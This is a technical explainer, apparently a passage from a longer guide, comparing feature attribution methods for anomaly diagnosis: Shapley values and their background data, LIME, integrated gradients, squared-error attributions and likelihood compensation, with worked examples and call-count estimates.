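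Suppose a feature in a linear model has a coefficient of 2 and averages 10 in January and 13 in June. For a June input where the feature is 14, its attribution is $2 \times (14 - 10) = 8$ with January rows as the background and $2 \times (14 - 13) = 2$ with June rows. The first attribution measures the input's difference from the January average, and the second measures its difference from the June average. An engineer investigating an alarm in June probably wants the second.

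When an operator is tracking drift, however, refreshing the background can hide the change they want to detect. The feature's average attribution in June is 6 with the January background but 0 with the June background. If the operator replaced the background every month, the average would always be 0, however far the feature drifted. For any model, when a batch serves as its own background, the average attributions sum to zero across features because of the efficiency property.

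An operator can avoid this by keeping a fixed background for tracking trends and a current one for explaining alarms. If the fixed background eventually has to change, the operator can explain one batch with both versions. Let $\Phi(X, G)$ be a feature's average attribution for batch $X$ with background $G$. The total change between an old and a new batch is then

$$\Phi(X_{\text{new}}, G_{\text{new}}) - \Phi(X_{\text{old}}, G_{\text{old}}) = \underbrace{\Phi(X_{\text{new}}, G_{\text{old}}) - \Phi(X_{\text{old}}, G_{\text{old}})}_{\text{change in the inputs}} + \underbrace{\Phi(X_{\text{new}}, G_{\text{new}}) - \Phi(X_{\text{new}}, G_{\text{old}})}_{\text{change of background}}.$$

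In the linear example, the inputs contribute +6 and the background contributes −6, so the total change is 0. The extra calculation doubles the computation for that batch only. Google Cloud's *Feature attributions for classification and regression* also warns that switching baselines can change attribution values significantly.

A current background also needs enough rows. Suppose the system saves 100 rows per day, its predictions have a standard deviation of 0.2, and their average rises by 0.001 per day. A longer history reduces the sampling error but makes the average row older.

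| Days of data in the background | Error from old rows | Standard error from sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.02 |
| 9 | 0.0045 | 0.0067 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

The combined error in the reference value is smallest at about nine days. With faster drift, a shorter history would be better.

Automatic refreshing can also add faults to the background. If an attack lasts several days, its readings gradually become part of what counts as normal, and the attributions for later attack readings shrink. Removing rows that raised an alarm helps only with attacks that the detector flagged. In the water-treatment study, 12.1% of the background rows were deliberately taken from attacks to match the training data, so the attributions compared each window with a mixture of normal operation and attacks.

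Conditional values and amortised explainers take more work to update because the user has to refit any model of the feature distribution and retrain the explainer, as well as replace the rows.

### Which method fits which time limit

The next table applies the feasibility test to one explanation at a time, except in the overnight row. It assumes ordinary black-box models can handle 1,000 calls per second one at a time, or 100,000 per second in large batches. The sampling entries for 50 features use one row of background data per feature order and assume suitable background data is available.

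| Model | Features | Time limit | Feasible method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Any number | Milliseconds | Exact formula |
| Tree ensemble | Tens to thousands | Usually milliseconds, longer for very large ensembles | TreeSHAP |
| Neural network | 50 | 10 milliseconds | Amortised explainer, if its errors are acceptable |
| Neural network, run in large batches | 50 | 200 milliseconds | Permutation sampling with about 390 orders |
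| Neural network on sensor windows, run in large batches | 690 inputs in 6 groups | 1 second | Exact values for the groups, with 500 background rows |
| Black box, one call at a time | 50 | 1 minute per alarm | Permutation sampling with about 1,170 orders |
| Black box, one call at a time | 50 | Overnight, for average attributions | One order for each of 10,000 inputs, in less than 9 minutes |
| Large language model, 50 calls at once | 20 sentences | 1 minute | Sampling with 2,000 calls, in about 40 seconds |
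| Large language model, 50 calls at once | 1,000 tokens | 1 minute | No accurate token-level estimate; group the tokens into sentences |

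## What can replace Shapley values when the data or the time is lacking?

Without background data, a user can still run LIME, or integrated gradients if there is a meaningful baseline. Both explain the model's prediction. To explain why an observed outcome differs from the prediction, a user can try likelihood compensation, which finds a small change to the input that would make the outcome look normal. This method needs no training data, but it can take more model calls than estimating Shapley values.

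### LIME and integrated gradients

LIME runs the model on about 1,000 random inputs near the one being explained, fits a sparse linear regression to the outputs, and uses the coefficients as attributions. In the worked example, with the model $f(x) = 2x_1 + x_2x_3$ and the input (1, 1, 1), the coefficients are close to the slopes given earlier, (2, 1, 1). They don't divide the prediction among the features, and the user has to decide how widely to spread the random inputs.

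Integrated gradients starts at a baseline $b$ and follows a straight line to the explained input. A feature's attribution is the distance it moves times the model's average slope along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(b + \alpha(x-b)\bigr)\,d\alpha.$$

With the baseline (0, 0, 0), the slope for feature 1 is always 2. The slope for feature 2 is the value of $x_3$, which rises from 0 to 1 and averages 0.5. The attributions are therefore (2, 0.5, 0.5), the same as the Shapley values. But the two methods disagree for the model $x_1^2x_2$ with the input (1, 1) and an all-zero baseline, where integrated gradients gives 2/3 and 1/3, while the Shapley values are 1/2 each.

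The attributions add up to $f(x) - f(b)$, so choosing the baseline $b$ raises the same difficulties as for baseline Shapley values. A user who can only query the model also has to estimate the gradients from extra model calls. A tree model's output changes in jumps and is flat elsewhere, so estimating its slopes requires fairly large changes to the input.

### Why the observed outcome cancels out

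Suppose a building uses much more energy than a model predicted. Let $y$ be the observed energy use. The obvious way to explain the discrepancy is to compute Shapley values for the deviation $F(x) = f(x) - y$ instead of for $f(x)$. But Idé and Abe prove that the attributions are the same for both. The observed outcome is the same number in every coalition, so it cancels from every marginal contribution:

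$$v_F(S) = v_f(S) - y,$$

$$v_F(S \cup \{i\}) - v_F(S) = v_f(S \cup \{i\}) - v_f(S).$$

In the worked example, the prediction is 3, and the attributions are (2, 0.5, 0.5) whether the observed outcome is 3, which is normal, or 300. Idé and Abe call methods with this property deviation-agnostic, and show that LIME and integrated gradients also have it. Subtracting the observed outcome $y$ changes only the intercept of the regression in LIME, and has no effect on the slopes in integrated gradients.

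Counting $y$ as an extra feature doesn't help if we use marginal Shapley values. $y$ enters $F$ as a separate term, so it gets its own attribution and leaves the others unchanged. Conditional Shapley values could change, because knowing $y$ provides information about the absent features, but estimating them would require data on inputs and outcomes together.

### Squared error restores the dependence on the outcome

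The proof works because $f(x) - y$ is linear in $y$. Squared error is not, so we can repeat the calculation with $L(x) = (f(x) - y)^2$. For a single baseline, write $f_S$ for the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. The marginal contribution of feature $i$ is then

$$(f_{S\cup\{i\}} - y)^2 - (f_S - y)^2 = f_{S\cup\{i\}}^2 - f_S^2 - 2y\,(f_{S\cup\{i\}} - f_S).$$

The term $y^2$ cancels, but a term in $y$ remains. Averaging over orders gives

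$$\phi_i(L) = \phi_i(f^2) - 2y\,\phi_i(f),$$

where $\phi_i(f^2)$ is the Shapley value for the squared prediction. The same formula holds for marginal values.

| Observed $y$ | Shapley values of $f(x) - y$ | Shapley values of $(f(x) - y)^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0.5, 0.5) | (1.33, 0.83, 0.83) |
| 3 | (2, 0.5, 0.5) | (−6.67, −1.17, −1.17) |
| 5 | (2, 0.5, 0.5) | (−14.67, −3.17, −3.17) |

Idé and Abe's conclusion that Shapley values cannot be a viable solution for explaining anomalies is too broad, because their argument rules out only the Shapley values of $f(x) - y$. Their own anomaly score is the negative log-likelihood of the outcome, which for Gaussian errors with a fixed variance is the squared error times a constant, plus another constant. The Shapley values of that score depend on the deviation.

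Using squared error requires the same background data and model calls, since the user only subtracts $y$ from each output and squares the result before averaging. The attributions are harder to interpret because they compare the error at the explained input with the error the baseline's prediction would have for the same outcome. When $y = 5$, the prediction of 3 is too low by 2 and the baseline's prediction of 0 is too low by 5, so all three attributions are negative. An engineer looking for the cause of the anomaly would learn only that every feature had reduced the error.

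The value function that Takeishi and Kawahara proposed for anomaly scores could also remove the need for background data. It fills in absent features with the nearby values that minimize the score. Suppose we apply it to squared error in the worked example, with $y = 2$ and changes of up to 1 allowed in each feature. Changing any one feature can bring the prediction down to 2, so the error is zero for every coalition except the full one, and each feature gets 1/3. This divides the error fairly but doesn't distinguish between the features.

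Solving a minimisation problem for every coalition would also take too long. Takeishi and Kawahara solve only $n+1$ problems, one for the empty coalition and one for each single feature. They average the solutions to fill in the absent features of larger coalitions, and consider this practical for about 100 to 500 features.

### How likelihood compensation works

In *Anomaly Attribution with Likelihood Compensation*, Idé, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2021) keep the outcome fixed and look for a nearby input for which it would have been normal, instead of dividing up the gap between the prediction and the outcome. The attributions are the changes needed to reach that input, $\delta = (\delta_1, \dots, \delta_n)$. For example, if the attribution for outside temperature is +3 degrees, the energy use would have looked more normal on a day 3 degrees warmer.

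Many different changes could make the outcome likely, so the method chooses one by minimising

$$\frac{[y - f(x+\delta)]^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i\delta_i^2 + \nu\sum_i|\delta_i|.$$

The first term measures the gap between the model's prediction at the changed input and the observed outcome, relative to $\sigma$, the typical size of the model's errors. The second term keeps the changes small, and the third sets unimportant ones to exactly zero. Idé and colleagues use both penalties because the third term alone tends to pick one feature at random from a correlated group.

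The calculation has six steps:

1. Rescale the features to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. Estimate $\sigma^2$, and start with $\delta$ close to zero.
3. For each feature $i$, change its value by a small random amount $h$, run the model and divide the change in output by $h$. Average the results over several values of $h$ to get an estimated slope $g_i$. Idé and Abe use ten.
4. Move the correction in the direction that reduces the gap, using a step size $\kappa$:

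$$u_i = (1-\kappa\lambda)\,\delta_i + \kappa\,\frac{y - f(x+\delta)}{\sigma^2}\,g_i.$$

5. Move each $u_i$ towards zero by $\kappa\nu$, stopping at zero if it gets there. The result is the new $\delta_i$.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until $\delta$ stops changing.

Suppose the observed outcome in the worked example is 2, so the prediction of 3 is too high by 1. For simplicity, we skip the rescaling and set $\sigma = 1$, $\lambda = 0$, $\nu = 1$ and $\kappa = 0.1$. The slopes are (2, 1, 1), so the first step gives $u = (-0.2, -0.1, -0.1)$. Moving each number towards zero by 0.1 leaves $\delta = (-0.1, 0, 0)$. Further steps change only feature 1, and $\delta$ settles at (−0.25, 0, 0), where the prediction is 2.5. If the model's typical error $\sigma$ were 0.1, the first entry of $\delta$ would settle at almost −0.5, and the prediction would be close to the observed 2.

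The penalties also affect which features the anomaly is attributed to. If we drop the sparsity penalty and use only a very weak squared penalty, the correction becomes about (−0.36, −0.15, −0.15). Both this and (−0.5, 0, 0) give a prediction of 2. Idé and Abe say that users have to tune $\nu$ by hand for each application, so two users could get different explanations for the same anomaly.

Idé and Abe (2023), in *Generative Perturbation Analysis for Probabilistic Black-Box Anomaly Attribution*, compare the methods on $f(x) = 2\cos(\pi x_1)\cos(\pi x_2)$ at the input (0.5, 0), where the prediction is 0. The exact attributions are:

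| Method | $y = 1$ | $y = 0$ | $y = -1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | (−6.28, 0) | (−6.28, 0) | (−6.28, 0) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | (−2, 0) | (−2, 0) | (−2, 0) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 1) | (−0.67, 2.67) | (−0.67, 2.67) | (−0.67, 2.67) |
| Shapley values, uniform distribution | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Likelihood compensation, weak penalties | (−0.17, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.17, 0) |

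Only likelihood compensation gives a zero when the outcome is normal and changes sign with the deviation.

The same function illustrates two problems with the method. If the outcome were 3, no input would produce it, because the function never exceeds 2. The search would stop at the nearest peak, with a correction of (−0.5, 0) and a prediction still too low by 1. At the input (0, 0) with an outcome of 1, moving either feature by 1/3 in either direction would make the prediction match the outcome. These four corrections are equally small, so the one the search returns would depend on its random starting point.

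### What data it still needs

The method needs the observed outcome, which may arrive long after the prediction. It also needs $\sigma^2$, which Idé and Abe estimate from held-out samples, meaning other inputs whose outcomes are known:

$$\sigma^2(x) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,\bigl[y^{(j)} - f(x^{(j)})\bigr]^2}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

The weights $w_j$ are larger for samples that resemble the explained input. These samples don't have to come from the training data, but a user with a single unusual input and no records has to guess $\sigma$ from prior knowledge. Rescaling the features also requires several samples, or at least some knowledge of each feature's usual range.

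If the held-out samples include other anomalies, the estimate of $\sigma^2$ will be too high, so the method allows a larger gap and makes smaller corrections. This can easily happen when an anomaly lasts several hours and only the explained hour is left out.

### Results on real data

In a California housing dataset, Idé and Abe explained the district whose house prices differed most from the model's prediction. The district had unusually large households, but likelihood compensation gave household size a score of almost zero because that feature had little to do with prices. Median income had the largest score, and it was positive, meaning that incomes were too low for such expensive houses.

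The methods often agree on which features matter. For the five largest anomalies in each of three datasets, Idé and Abe compared the top quarter of features under each method. On average, Shapley values shared 67–80% of these features with likelihood compensation, and LIME shared 80–100%. The methods agreed less reliably on the signs. For someone who only wants to know which features to check first, being deviation-agnostic may therefore matter less than the proof suggests.

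The main practical test used an office building in India, where a commercial tool predicted energy use from 12 variables, including temperature, humidity, time of day and day of the week. The researchers had one month of hourly inputs and outcomes but no access to the training data. They first interviewed ten professionals, who most wanted to know how uncertain the forecasts were and to diagnose anomalies afterwards. *Explaining what went wrong* (Ide, 2024) describes the situation behind the project. A building owner saw a large gap between forecast and actual energy use and suspected a problem with the air conditioning.

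Energy use was most anomalous on 2 October and from 18 to 20 October. For each day, the researchers computed a single correction for all 24 hourly samples by averaging the first term of the objective over them. Around Thursday 19 October, the largest corrections were to the time of day and to the variables that mark Saturdays and Sundays, which suggested that the building was being used as if it were a weekend. Both the 2nd and the 19th were national holidays, and the researchers concluded that the model lacked a full calendar and that the equipment was probably fine. LIME showed much the same weekly pattern all month, even on the anomalous days.

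Idé and Abe report that the professionals highly appreciated these insights, and that IBM has since included the method in a software product. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because it is the developers' own summary of the feedback, without ratings or a controlled comparison. The experts' preferences also determined how sparse the explanations were. The corrected input changed the weekend markers on a Thursday, so it did not describe a real day. The explanation was still useful, but likelihood compensation can run the model on impossible inputs, as marginal Shapley values can.

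### Is it faster than estimating Shapley values?

With 12 features and ten perturbations per feature, each iteration takes 121 model calls per sample, including one at the current input. The 24 samples for one day take 2,904 calls per iteration. If the method converges after 100 iterations, the total is about 290,000 calls.

Permutation sampling with one background row per order takes 13 model calls per order. A margin of 0.01 needs 384 orders, as estimated earlier, so separate attributions for each of the 24 hourly samples take about 120,000 calls. If the user only wants the day's average, 16 orders per hour give the same precision with about 5,000 calls. Exact Shapley values with a single baseline would take about 98,000 calls for all 24 hours, fewer than the 120,000 for sampling.

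The next table gives the number of model calls for one sample with 12 features when the user can only query the model. For integrated gradients, the path is divided into 100 intervals.

| Method | What the user needs | Model calls | What the attributions describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Nothing beyond the input | About 1,000 | The prediction's response to small changes |
| Integrated gradients | A baseline | About 12,200, or 101 gradient computations with access to the internals | The difference from the baseline's prediction |
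| Marginal Shapley values, 384 orders | Background rows | About 5,000 | The difference from the average prediction |
| Likelihood compensation, 100 iterations | The outcome and the typical error | About 12,100 | The change that would make the outcome more likely |

An earlier test by Idé and colleagues compared likelihood compensation with exact Shapley values, not sampled ones. On a housing model with 13 features, the Shapley values took about an hour per sample on a laptop, while likelihood compensation took several seconds. The exact computation averaged over the training data and went through 53,248 combinations of a feature and a coalition. Sampling 384 orders would have taken 5,376 model calls. Their version of likelihood compensation used 1,000 random inputs per iteration to estimate the slopes, so it would have passed that number in its sixth iteration.

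In the building case, Idé and Abe left out Shapley values because they had no training data, not because of the computation. The month of hourly readings could have served as background rows, but explaining the deviation would also have required switching to squared error.

### Adding uncertainty to the scores

Likelihood compensation gives one number per feature, without a measure of uncertainty. Generative perturbation analysis, which Idé and Abe introduced in the paper with the cosine example, gives a probability distribution instead. It starts by assuming that corrections are probably close to zero, then gives more weight to those that would make the observed outcome likely. It also treats the size of the model's errors as uncertain, so a poor estimate of $\sigma$ affects the result less.

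The calculation first finds the most probable correction, much as before. It then varies each feature's correction one at a time, holding the others at their most probable values. A narrow peak away from zero means the anomaly is clearly attributable to that feature. A broad, flat curve means changing the feature hardly affects how well the model fits the outcome. BayLIME, a version of LIME with uncertainty estimates, gave every feature the same spread in a test because its formula for the spread doesn't depend on the model.

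Varying one feature at a time can hide other explanations. In the worked example with an outcome of 2, lowering feature 1 by 0.5 closes the gap, but so does lowering feature 2 by 1. If the calculation holds feature 1 at its corrected value, any change to feature 2 makes the fit worse, so the curve for feature 2 peaks at zero and the user could wrongly rule out feature 2 as an explanation.
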